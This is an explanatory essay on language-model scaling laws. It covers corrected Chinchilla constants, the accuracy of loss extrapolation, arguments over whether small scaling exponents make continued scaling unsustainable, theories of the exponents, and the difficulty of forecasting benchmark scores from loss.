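A loss of 1.937 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of 14.4%, and a loss of 1.865 to 15.5%. These are geometric averages over tokens, including many that both models would predict almost perfectly. Halving the reducible loss would take about 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.154)).

The 3.7% drop is compatible with the 11% drop in Kaplan's formula. Because Chinchilla's formula has a floor, each tenfold increase in compute removes a smaller share of the total loss than the one before. Its slope matches Kaplan's at a total loss of about 2.5, where roughly a third of the loss is still reducible. For the Chinchilla model, only about an eighth is. Kaplan's team measured smaller models, where the curve is steeper, and their formula has no floor, so it predicts the same percentage drop at every scale.

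### The corrected constants

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues checked the formula by reconstructing the data from Hoffmann and colleagues' plots and repeating the third method. The published constants fitted the reconstructed data poorly and disagreed with the results of the other two methods. The published margins of error were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take over 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

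Their new fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. In practice, it mainly changes the recommended model size. For Chinchilla's compute, the published constants give an optimal model of about 33 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, less than half the size of the model DeepMind built. Part of that mismatch comes from rounding the exponents to two decimals. The corrected constants give about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to the real Chinchilla.

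The table repeats the tenfold step, again from 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Reducible loss, before and after | 0.247, 0.175 | 0.156, 0.103 |
| Fall in reducible loss | 29% | 34% |
| Total loss, before and after | 1.937, 1.865 | 1.976, 1.923 |
| Fall in total loss | 3.7% | 2.7% |
| Compute to halve the reducible loss | 91 times | 49 times |

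The correction raises the scaling exponent for compute to 0.178, so a tenfold increase in compute now removes a larger share of the reducible loss. But the total loss falls by less, because the higher floor leaves less to remove. The two estimates of the floor differ by 0.13, which is more than the drop in loss from a tenfold increase under either set of constants. Any percentage reduction in reducible loss therefore depends heavily on the estimate of the floor. Whether to subtract the floor at all is part of the later argument over whether these returns are sustainable.

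### What the formula covers

A scaling law for loss predicts only the average loss on new text of the same kind as the training text, and does not cover performance on tasks. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other web pages. The loss on these texts was higher by a nearly constant amount, but it fell in parallel with the loss on text like the training data. This is encouraging, though all the texts they tested were ordinary writing.

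The constants are also specific to one combination of model type, data mixture, training method and way of splitting text into tokens. Splitting text differently changes the loss even if the model is equally good, so a loss of 1.94 from one developer may be no better than 2.1 from another. Changing the training method can also move the curve. In Ferbach and colleagues' tests, AdamW, a standard method, needed up to 40% more compute than their new one to reach the same loss.

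Chinchilla's formula also assumes that the model never trains on the same text twice. For a fixed amount of data, the formula predicts that loss falls with every added parameter, but a model that trains on a small dataset many times can start to memorise it and do worse on new text. The formula therefore doesn't apply to a developer who has ten times the compute but no additional text.

Even with everything else held constant, the fit applies only to runs of roughly the same sizes as those used to produce it. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory behind their formulas, which made it hard to know when to trust them. Barkeshli and colleagues argue that Chinchilla's formula also lacks theoretical support and often fits worse than separate curves for model size and data.

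### How well extrapolation has held

The best test is to publish a forecast before training the model. Will Held and Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, did this with a family of models called Delphi. The family covers twelve compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026, *Hinted Scaling Laws*). The Marin team used the smaller runs to forecast the final loss of the largest, a model with 25 billion parameters trained on 628 billion tokens. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss, although it relied on runs with 300 times less compute.

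Total loss changes so slowly with compute that a small percentage error, such as 0.2%, can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. By Chinchilla's formula, a 0.2% difference in loss at this scale corresponds to about a 10% difference in compute. That is still very accurate for a forecast across a 300-fold increase in compute. The main weakness is that there was only one run at 10²³ FLOP, while each smaller budget had three runs with different random starting points.

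Marin has since repeated the exercise with a mixture-of-experts model, a design that uses only some of its parameters on each token. The team forecast a loss of 2.252 for another run of 10²³ FLOP, and the actual loss was lower (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). Outside language, *Predict before you train* (2026) reports five forecasts for particle-physics models trained with up to 113 times more compute than any in the fit. All five forecasts were within 1% of the actual results.

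Other tests went less well. *Skaling* (2026) compares several formulas on 112 high-compute runs, after fitting them to runs that used less compute. Chinchilla's formula was off by about 2.3% on average, and by 3.5% for runs whose balance of parameters and data was close to the best. A 3.5% error is about as large as the gain from ten times more compute calculated above. A simple power law fitted only to runs with the same ratio of tokens to parameters had an error of just 0.8% near the best balance. The same approach may have contributed to Delphi's success, since its team kept the recipe consistent and looked for the best model size at each compute budget. It seems easier to predict the loss when models are scaled up in one carefully chosen way than to predict it for every combination of model size and data.

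The floor is another common source of error in forecasts. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tests loss forecasts for Pythia, an older family of open models, on passages from novels. A power law without a floor, fitted to five small models, underestimated the 12-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.50. Adding a floor cut the average error from 22% to 6% on one version of Pythia and to 10% on another. The paper also tests how reliably small runs show the best way to divide compute between model size and training data. The estimated exponent for that division was 0.67 from a small pilot sample and 0.48 from the full sample, a difference almost as large as the one between Kaplan's exponent and Chinchilla's.

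These errors grow as a forecast extends to larger amounts of compute. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast's range in proportion to the logarithm of the increase. If the exponent is wrong by 0.01, the forecast of the reducible loss is off by about 2% after one tenfold increase and 7% after three. *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), which draws on 485 published models and more than 1,000 fitted laws, found that forecasts were generally most accurate when they came from models close in size to the one being predicted. But because results vary with the random starting point, several small runs are sometimes more useful than one large one. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that judged laws fitted to small models unreliable.

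The curve might also bend. Ferbach and colleagues fitted their runs with a broken power law, which has two falling terms above the floor:

L = a + b × C^(−c) + e × C^(−f).

The term that dominates in small runs has an exponent of about 0.115, and the term that dominates in large runs has an exponent of about 0.032. Ten times the compute therefore reduces the first term by 23% but the second by only 7%. If that pattern continued, the returns to large training runs would be far worse than Chinchilla's formula implies.

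There are good reasons to be cautious about the smaller exponent. The largest model in the fit had 2.6 billion parameters and used about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute in Delphi's largest run. Ferbach and colleagues were comparing training methods and needed a curve that fitted all of them over that range. A term with an exponent of 0.032 falls by only 16% when compute grows 250-fold, so it is hard to distinguish from a slightly higher floor. Telling them apart would take runs with the same recipe over a much wider range of compute.

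## Whether the exponents are too small to be sustainable

Even if loss keeps following a power law, a small scaling exponent means that each improvement takes many times more compute than the one before. Several researchers conclude that developers therefore cannot keep scaling for long. The strength of their argument depends largely on what counts as a model's error and on whether anything could raise the exponent.

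### The twentieth power

Toby Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox*, which Forethought published in January 2025, that scaling laws show poor returns and that their smoothness hides this. He starts from Kaplan and colleagues' formula, in which loss falls as C^(−0.05), and turns it around. If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, then

C = k × accuracy^20,

where k is a constant. Doubling the accuracy, which means halving the loss, takes 2^20 or about a million times the compute. On Kaplan's graph, that is the distance between a loss of 6 and a loss of 3. By the same inversion, the data needed grows as the 11th power of accuracy and the number of parameters as the 13th.

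Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its size, but Ord points out that those powers rarely exceed 3. Even a seventh power restricts the CCSD(T) method in chemistry to small molecules. Ord also notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of its predecessor. People noticed the improvement both times, but in most areas of life they would expect that from 70 times the resources.

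The 20th power depends on defining accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss. By that definition, a million-fold increase in compute that cuts the loss from 6 to 3 doubles accuracy, but it also raises the typical probability of the right token twentyfold, from 0.25% to 5%.

### Comparison with simulation

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, compare the exponents with those of computer simulation methods. One such method replaces a smooth curve with its values at N evenly spaced points. Its error typically falls as N^(−2), so doubling the number of points cuts the error to a quarter. Random sampling has an exponent of 1/2, which scientists already find troublesome. For language models, Coveney and Succi use a round figure of 0.1, which is generous because all of Kaplan's exponents are lower.

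In a sequel, *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) calculate that halving the loss with an exponent of 0.1 takes 2^10 = 1,024 times the resources. The table compares the exponents, with grid points as the resource in the first row, samples in the second, data or parameters in the third, and compute in the others.

| What falls | Exponent | Fall from ten times the resource | Resource to halve it | Resource to cut it to a tenth |
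|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid error, one dimension | 2 | 99% | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Random sampling error | 0.5 | 68% | 4 times | 100 times |
| Total loss, Coveney and Succi's round figure | 0.1 | 21% | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| Total loss, Kaplan | 0.05 | 11% | About a million times | 10²⁰ times |
| Reducible loss, Chinchilla as published | 0.154 | 30% | 91 times | About 3 million times |
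| Reducible loss, Chinchilla corrected | 0.178 | 34% | 49 times | About 400,000 times |

The grid's exponent of 2 applies only in one dimension. In d dimensions, the same number of points has to cover a volume, so the exponent falls to 2/d. Coveney and Succi acknowledge that in more than 20 dimensions, such a grid does worse than a language model. They treat a text of 100 ten-letter words as a point in 1,000 dimensions, where the grid's exponent would be 0.002.

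Random sampling keeps its exponent of 1/2 in any number of dimensions, but it is usually used just to estimate an average, such as the share of voters who support a candidate. A language model has the harder task of learning a different set of probabilities for every passage it might read.

Coveney and Succi suggest that language models have low exponents because extreme values are far more common in the numbers inside them than in a bell curve. In their example, the extremes reach 100 times the typical scale, and an estimate needs 100² = 10,000 times as many samples to be equally accurate. But these extremes only multiply the error by a constant. The error still shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, which is an exponent of 1/2, so the example does not explain an exponent of 0.1.

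They also blame chance correlations, which increasingly outnumber real ones as a dataset grows. Chance correlations probably do make learning harder. But researchers measure loss on text the model has not seen, where those correlations do not help, and that loss has kept falling.

### Whether the floor counts as error

The comparison with simulation treats loss as an error that should shrink to zero, but no model can remove the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of the text. Coveney and Succi admit that treating loss this way is not quite right and call it a "pseudo-metric". Liu argues more specifically in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that early scaling laws had biased exponents because they assumed a loss floor of zero.

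*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found signs of such a floor in four families of open models. It extrapolated their loss curves to infinitely wide models and found that the loss stayed above zero, which it attributed to uncertainty in language itself.

Succi and colleagues reply that the floor makes the returns worse. They write the loss, as a fraction of its starting value, as

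L = p + (1 − p) × N^(−α),

where p is the floor and N is the amount of data, parameters or compute. They then calculate a "running exponent", the slope of the curve at a given N on two logarithmic axes. It works out as

running exponent = α × reducible loss / total loss.

With α = 1/3 and a floor of 0.1, the reducible loss at N = 1 million is 0.009 and the total loss is 0.109, so the running exponent is only 0.03. The floor exceeds the reducible loss once N passes 729. Succi and colleagues conclude that large models operate on the flat part of the curve, where Chinchilla's higher exponents no longer matter.

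Their algebra is correct, and the result is even more extreme with Chinchilla's published constants, which give a running exponent for compute of about 0.02 at the size of the Chinchilla model, less than half of Kaplan's 0.05. Ord noticed the same bend in DeepMind's curve and took it as a sign of worse scaling. No amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss of 1.937, because the resulting loss of 0.97 would be below the floor.

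Some of a model's loss comes from unpredictability in the text rather than from the model's mistakes. A model predicting tosses of a fair coin can do no better than give heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each, for a loss of 0.69. As the model approaches that loss, its running exponent approaches zero. A low running exponent can therefore mean either that a model learns slowly or that it has little left to learn.

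The comparison with random sampling also requires subtracting the floor from the loss. A pollster's error is the difference between the estimated and true shares of voters, and it does not include the disagreement among voters themselves. The equivalent error for a language model is the gap between its probabilities and the true ones.

Succi and colleagues object that giving up zero loss as the target also gives up consistency, the requirement that a numerical method reach the right answer given unlimited resources. But the right answer here is the true probabilities, and a model that reached the true floor would predict them. Consistency therefore requires only the reducible loss to vanish, and the total loss can stay above zero.

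With the floor removed, halving the model's remaining error, its reducible loss, takes 49 to 91 times the compute, far less than 1,024 or a million times. This is still much worse than random sampling, where a pollster can halve the error with four times as many respondents. The difference is larger in a fairer comparison, which uses the model's error in the probabilities. When the model is already close to the true probabilities, its reducible loss is roughly proportional to the square of that error, so halving the error means cutting the loss to a quarter, which takes about 2,400 to 8,300 times the compute. Liu's correction removes the most extreme numbers, but the returns are still poor.

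The fitted floor may also include more than the unpredictability of language. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, divides the uncertainty that no model can remove into a part that more context would resolve and a part inherent in an ambiguous task. For example, a murderer's name may be unpredictable from the last page of a novel but obvious to someone who has read the whole book. A longer input would supply the missing pages, which more training compute would not do.

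An average floor is also a poor guide to individual questions. When a question has one right answer, nearly all of the loss on it is due to model error. Coveney and Succi care most about scientific reliability, where many questions are of this kind. We can infer little about performance on those questions from average loss on ordinary text, whether or not the floor is subtracted.

### Where the exponents might come from

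Ord cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about three each year. He argues that this changes the constant in the scaling law but not the exponent. Each threefold saving has the same effect as a one-time increase in compute of about half an order of magnitude, whereas a higher exponent would make every later tenfold increase more valuable. If the exponent rose from 0.154 to 0.3, for example, ten times more compute would cut reducible loss by 50% instead of 30%. Theories of the exponent differ on whether developers could raise it by changing the data, by changing the model, or not at all.

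Succi and colleagues favour a theory by Sharma and Kaplan based on the shape of the data. Real data take up only a small part of the space of possible inputs. They lie near a surface with d dimensions, where d is the number of independent coordinates needed to specify a point on it. The exponent for model size then follows in three steps:

1. A model with N parameters divides the surface into about N cells, each with sides of length N^(−1/d).
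2. Inside each cell, the model approximates a smooth function with a straight piece. The error grows as the square of the cell's side, so the squared error grows as its fourth power.
3. If loss is proportional to the squared error, it falls as N^(−4/d).

The formula 4/d, where d is the number of dimensions, gives an exponent of 0.1 for a surface with 40 dimensions. Succi and colleagues put the dimension for modern chatbots at around 100, which gives 0.04, and say that rough functions would lower the exponent further. They conclude that any dataset with more than 40 dimensions gives a model an exponent below 0.1. But they also describe 4/d as a lower bound, which doesn't support that conclusion because the actual exponent could be higher. If the formula were exact, Chinchilla's model-size exponent of 0.34 would imply only about 12 dimensions.

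On this theory, developers could raise the exponent by using data with fewer dimensions or by approximating each cell more accurately. Using quadratic functions instead of linear ones, for example, would raise it from 4/d to 6/d. More efficient training alone would not change the exponent.

Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that models learn separate skills, starting with those the text requires most often. Suppose the frequency of the ith most common skill is proportional to i^(−a), where a is greater than 1. A model with room for m skills learns the first m, and its loss comes from the rest. Adding up the frequencies of the remaining skills gives a loss proportional to m^(−(a−1)). If a is 1.1, the exponent is 0.1, and doubling the room for skills removes only 7% of the loss because the newly learned skills are rare.

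The exponent in this theory comes from the data, so to change it a developer would have to change which skills the data teach and how often. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) cites work that gives this idea some support, in which Sorscher and colleagues beat a power law by selecting training data carefully. It also cites evidence against the theory from Barkeshli and colleagues, who found power laws in models trained on random walks, which had no power-law structure. Liu and colleagues found that token frequencies in text have an exponent close to 1. If each token counted as a skill, a − 1 would be close to zero and larger models would barely improve, though tokens may be the wrong unit.

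Liu and colleagues' own theory is about how models store what they learn. Each layer of a model represents text as a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width. A space with m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to one another, but a model needs to represent many more features than that. It can store them as overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition.

The researchers tested this in small networks trained to compress and reconstruct artificial data. They controlled superposition with a training setting that shrinks or enlarges the network's weights. With little superposition, a network stored only the most frequent features, and its loss followed the a − 1 rule from the theory of rare skills. With strong superposition, it stored all the features, and the loss fell as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies.

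The second result comes from geometry. When many directions share the m dimensions of a model of width m, the typical overlap between two of them is about 1/√m, and the resulting loss is proportional to the square of that, 1/m. At a width of 1,000, the overlap is about 3%, and doubling the width halves this part of the loss. In the open models, which ranged from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, loss above the floor fell with an exponent of 0.91 in width, close to the predicted 1.

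Liu later added two sources of loss. Layers in current models mostly do similar work and average out one another's errors, so one part of the loss falls as 1/depth, where depth is the number of layers. Training also slows as the model learns to make confident predictions, so another part falls as the inverse cube root of training time. The number of parameters, N, grows as width squared times depth, so if width and depth grow together, loss falls as N^(−1/3). Loss also falls as D^(−1/3), where D is the amount of training data. Dividing compute, C, between parameters and data makes loss fall as C^(−1/6).

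An exponent of 1/6, or 0.167, lies between the values from the published and corrected Chinchilla constants. Liu also fitted the full formula to about 200 of the lowest losses in the reconstructed Chinchilla data and got exponents of 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for data. The agreement is good, although the data exponent is more than three standard errors below 1/3.

If Liu is right, the exponent depends mainly on the model's architecture, and the mix of features in the text affects only the constant. He speculates that giving layers different jobs could raise the compute exponent to 1/5. Having the model first narrow its prediction to a group of likely words might raise it to 1/3, and making both changes might raise it to 1/2. At 1/2, halving the reducible loss would take four times the compute instead of 64. No experiment has yet shown these gains, and Liu is less confident about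 the second change. He and his colleagues also wrote in 2025 that making models wider was reaching its limits because it was inefficient. So they disagree with the pessimists more about the size and cause of the exponent than about whether returns diminish.

Cagnetta and colleagues derive the exponent for data from two measurements of text. One is how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance, which they describe as n^(−β) for tokens n places apart. The other is how much easier the next token becomes to predict with more context. Its remaining unpredictability after n tokens approaches its final value as n^(−γ). The argument runs as follows:

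1. In a dataset of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2).
2. A model can learn from a correlation only if it stands out from the noise. This happens up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)), which is the longest context the model can use.
3. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, most of its remaining loss comes from ignoring what lies beyond. Putting the distance into the formula for unpredictability gives a reducible loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

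The researchers tested the formula on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, giving a predicted exponent of 0.185. Ten times the text would let a model use a context 3.7 times as long and remove 35% of its reducible loss. For WikiText, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions were consistent with the losses of models the researchers trained from scratch, and they did not adjust the formula to fit those losses.

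This is the most direct test of any of these theories, but it covers only contexts of a few dozen tokens. Large models train on trillions of tokens and can use contexts of 100,000 or more. In WikiText, the rate at which correlations decline already changed beyond about 32 tokens. The test also had to rely on estimates of γ from trained models, because counting every possible context would have taken far too much data. Different model types gave similar values, which suggests that γ mostly reflects the text.

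Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that a broad class of deep networks may share the same exponent on a given dataset and differ only in their constants. Better architectures within that class would then save compute without improving the exponent. A different class might have a better exponent. On artificial data with a simple hierarchical structure, some convolutional networks, which are more common in image recognition, have already outperformed transformers.

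Liu expects a data exponent of about 1/3 for any text, while Cagnetta's team expects the exponent to vary between datasets. Part of the difference may come from the training setups, since Liu assumes that the model sees each piece of text once, and Cagnetta's team studied models limited by the amount of text rather than by compute. Training the same architecture on large corpora with different correlation patterns would help settle whether the exponent depends on the text.

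### Poor returns can still be worth buying

Ord's conclusion is less bleak than his 20th-power figure suggests. He argues that scaling impressed early advocates, such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, because developers had so much room to spend more. A large company could still afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the potential benefits were enormous. If AI could replace more than half of human labour, even a very inefficient way of building it might be worth the money.

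The value of a model may also rise much faster than its accuracy. With Kaplan's exponent, ten times the compute raises accuracy by only 12%. For that to make the model ten times as valuable, value would have to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, which sounds implausible as a general rule. Even if value doesn't generally grow that fast, spending $10 billion instead of $1 billion pays off if the better model is worth at least $9 billion more. Ord adds that returns rising faster than costs would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. He offers this as a possibility and does not estimate how value depends on accuracy.

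Organisations sometimes keep buying more compute even when the exponent is very small. NOAA bought larger computers for decades, although the fitted exponent for its three-day weather forecasts, about 0.036, is lower than Kaplan's. It could afford to because computers became much cheaper to buy and run.

Lu makes a similar argument for language models. Better hardware and software cut what a developer pays for each operation, so progress can stay affordable even if the exponent never changes. In Lu's model, a developer uses the same amount of energy every year while the number of operations per unit of energy doubles g times a year. After t years, the fraction of the original reducible loss that remains is

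(1 + (2^(gt) − 1) / (g × ln 2))^(−κ),

where κ is the scaling exponent for compute. With one doubling every two years, total compute grows about 90-fold in a decade. At Chinchilla's exponent of 0.154, this halves the reducible loss. Without any gains in efficiency, compute grows 11-fold and the reducible loss falls by 31%. Lu's own example uses a lower exponent of 0.063, for which the same decade of doublings removes only about 25%.

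Coveney and Succi do a similar calculation and find the result discouraging. With an exponent of 0.1, they say, a model's information would double only once a decade even if its data doubled every year. Lu sees similarly slow returns as a reason for engineers to keep looking for efficiency gains. His argument explains how progress can continue, but it depends on the doublings continuing, and he does not test it with new experiments.

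Whether scaling is sustainable also depends on how fast developers increase compute. Ord cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that training compute had been growing fourfold each year. If efficiency doubles every two years, it rises by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so energy use has to grow by a factor of about 2.8 a year to keep up that pace. After a decade, energy use would be about 30,000 times higher. Succi and colleagues' warning of "energy burnout" is reasonable at that pace, even with a much better exponent. At Lu's pace, energy use would not grow, but the next tenfold increase in total compute would take more than four years.

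## From lower loss to better performance on tasks

Developers and their customers want to know which problems a model will solve, but its loss can be a poor guide because most tokens in a text have little to do with any particular skill.

Suppose that one token in 1,000 is the result of a calculation, and that a model assigns the right result a probability of 1%. A better model assigns it 90%, so it mostly succeeds at arithmetic where the first model failed. This lowers the average loss by ln(90)/1,000, or 0.0045. According to Chinchilla's published formula, training Chinchilla with ten times the compute would lower its loss by 0.072, which is 16 times as much. The improvement in arithmetic accounts for only about 0.2% of the total loss, roughly the margin of error in Marin's forecast for the largest Delphi model. A developer could therefore forecast the loss that accurately and still not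 know whether the next model will be able to do arithmetic.

Loss is still useful for predicting task scores when models have similar training. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites several studies in which models with the same loss tended to get the same scores, even if one had more parameters and the other was trained on more text. Many forecasters therefore predict loss from compute, then scores from loss.

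### Forecasting a score in two steps

The usual method starts with a series of small models.

1. The developer fits a curve that relates compute to loss. This is often the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark rather than on ordinary text.
2. The developer fits a second curve, usually S-shaped, that relates this loss to the benchmark score.

The first curve gives the expected loss of the large model, and the second turns that loss into an expected score. Meta used this method for its Llama 3 models in 2024, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). Meta first related compute to the loss on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into accuracy.

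One advantage is that the second curve can come from other developers' models. Van Adrichem and colleagues report that Will Held did this for Delphi because Delphi's own models scored too close to chance to show a trend.

OpenAI had made a well-known forecast a year before Llama 3. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on a private collection of code, using models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI also forecast part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. This second forecast skipped the loss and related compute directly to the share of attempts that passed:

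−(average of log pass rate) = a × C^(−k),

where C is training compute and a and k are fitted constants. OpenAI registered its forecasts before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the group that OpenAI chose to show and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

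That is good evidence that some scores are predictable across three orders of magnitude. However, the formula only works for problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts, so it could not forecast an ability that the small models lacked completely.

OpenAI also gave an example of a task that would have misled forecasters, called hindsight neglect. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In all the worked examples it sees first, good bets won and bad bets lost. It is then asked about a good bet that lost or a bad one that won. A model that has learned the wrong pattern will judge the bet by its outcome. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, larger models may do worse on such tasks because they are more confident in a tempting wrong answer. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from smaller models would have given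 the wrong forecast.

### How many tasks improve smoothly

Lourie and colleagues examined how common such exceptions are by plotting scores against loss for 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, varied too much to give a clear curve, showed no trend, or stayed flat before suddenly rising.

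The curve relating loss to test scores also depends on which text is used to measure loss, even if the models and the test stay the same. The researchers compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models when the researchers measured loss on C4, but at a lower loss when they measured it on computer code.

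The pattern on a given test also changed from one study to another. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, went up and down in Gadre and colleagues' data but followed a clean curve in another team's. The two teams had trained different models and used different numbers of answer choices. The second team's models showed no trend on another test, BoolQ, only because their losses were too similar to reveal one.

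The 61% figure for unpredictable tasks can't be generalized to all abilities, because Gadre and colleagues' largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, and a test that is too hard for every model in a study will show no trend. Krajewski and colleagues also note that the logarithm of the study's average error across tasks formed a nearly straight line when plotted against loss. Irregularities in individual tasks partly cancel out in an average. A developer may therefore have a good forecast of the average score and a poor one for the task that matters most.

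### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeed. The abilities that appear this way became known as emergent abilities. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump can come from the way researchers score the task.

In an invented example, a model works out a sum with a ten-digit answer, which counts as correct only if every digit is right. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 percentage points to the chance of getting each digit right, and mistakes in different digits are independent.

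| Compute | Each digit right | All ten digits right | Log probability of the full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | −6.9 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% | −5.1 |
| 100 | 70% | 2.8% | −3.6 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 10.7% | −2.2 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 34.9% | −1.1 |

On a test of 100 such sums, the two smallest models would probably get none or one right, and the largest about 35. The digit scores and log probabilities improve steadily from the smallest model up, but someone who saw only the test scores might think the ability had appeared suddenly.

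For a person who needs the right sum, the jump is still real, because an answer with one wrong digit is still wrong. Schaeffer's point matters more for forecasting, because a finer score can reveal progress before the model becomes useful. However, Lourie and colleagues note that some jumps remain after researchers change the score, and Krajewski and colleagues cite work by Du and colleagues that links jumps to the loss falling below a threshold.

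Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities that a model gives to the wrong options, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A model might raise the probability of the right answer from 25% to 35% and still choose a wrong answer to which it gives 40%. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change as well.

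### Better forecasts of scores

Krajewski and colleagues, a team at Apple, argue that the two-step method is part of the trouble, because a small error in the forecast loss can grow when the second curve turns it into a score. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and related compute directly to accuracy:

−log Q = A / C^α,

where Q is the share of correct answers after a correction for guessing, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If α is 0.3, ten times the compute halves the logarithm, which is the same as taking the square root of the score. A model that starts at 1% would go to 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%. The formula therefore gives an S-shaped curve, with its largest gains in the middle.

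The team fitted this formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on larger ones. Its predictions missed the actual scores on twelve benchmarks by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The error ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. In a comparison with the two-step method, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7.

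These results show that individual scores can be predictable when the training recipe stays the same. But the largest test run used only 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, so the forecasts covered less than a tenfold increase. The team also excluded scores less than 5 points above chance from the fit, so its method needs small models that can already do some of the task.

Van Adrichem and colleagues found a way to make forecasts using models that can solve almost none of the problems on their own. They give the models hints, such as the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some of its words hidden. In a third method, a stronger model that has seen the solution helps choose each token. With help, the models start to solve problems, and their accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help. The researchers then fit a single surface relating accuracy to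 compute and help, and use it to forecast the accuracy of a large model with no help.

They tested this on GSM8K with the Delphi models. Without hints, every model below 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%, and the model at 10²³ FLOP scored 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP predicted a score 13 points too low for the largest model. Including models of up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. With hints from the stronger model, the forecast from runs of up to 10²⁰ FLOP was within 3 points of the actual score, despite the thousandfold gap in compute. The jump would look like a sudden new ability on an ordinary chart, but it was predictable from the small models.

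Across the Delphi models and several families of finished models, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The method requires worked solutions, and its forecasts for the finished models were poor when the stronger model came from the same family. It is also sensitive to random variation between training runs. When most compute levels had only their original single run, the average error for Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The large models already existed, so these forecasts were reconstructions of known results, whereas OpenAI had registered its forecasts in advance.

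### One to two points per tenfold?

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) claims that each tenfold increase in compute now adds only 1 to 2 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and concludes that scale alone will not lead to artificial general intelligence.

The calculation draws an S-shaped curve through two models. It lists training compute as 1 billion PFLOP (10²⁴ FLOP) for Llama 3 70B and 10 billion PFLOP (10²⁵ FLOP) for Claude 4.1. The Llama figure looks too low, because Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, and the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With that correction, the two models' compute differs by a factor of only about 1.6, which is far too little to show what a tenfold increase does. The essay gives no source for Claude's compute.

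Shukla also takes 0.34 as Chinchilla's scaling exponent for compute, but in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula 0.34 is the exponent for model size. The exponent for compute works out to about 0.154.

The ceiling matters even more. The curve levels off near 95%, but this ceiling is an assumption, because two scores cannot determine the midpoint, steepness and ceiling of an S-shaped curve. The assumption itself makes gains small near the top, since a model at 90% can gain at most 5 points from any amount of compute.

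The essay's figures do not support a steady 1 to 2 points either. They give a gain of about 12 points per tenfold increase at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 points at 10²⁶, and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷. Adding up gains at these rates from the essay's 90% at 10²⁵ FLOP gives about 97% at 10²⁶ and eventually over 99%, well above the supposed ceiling.

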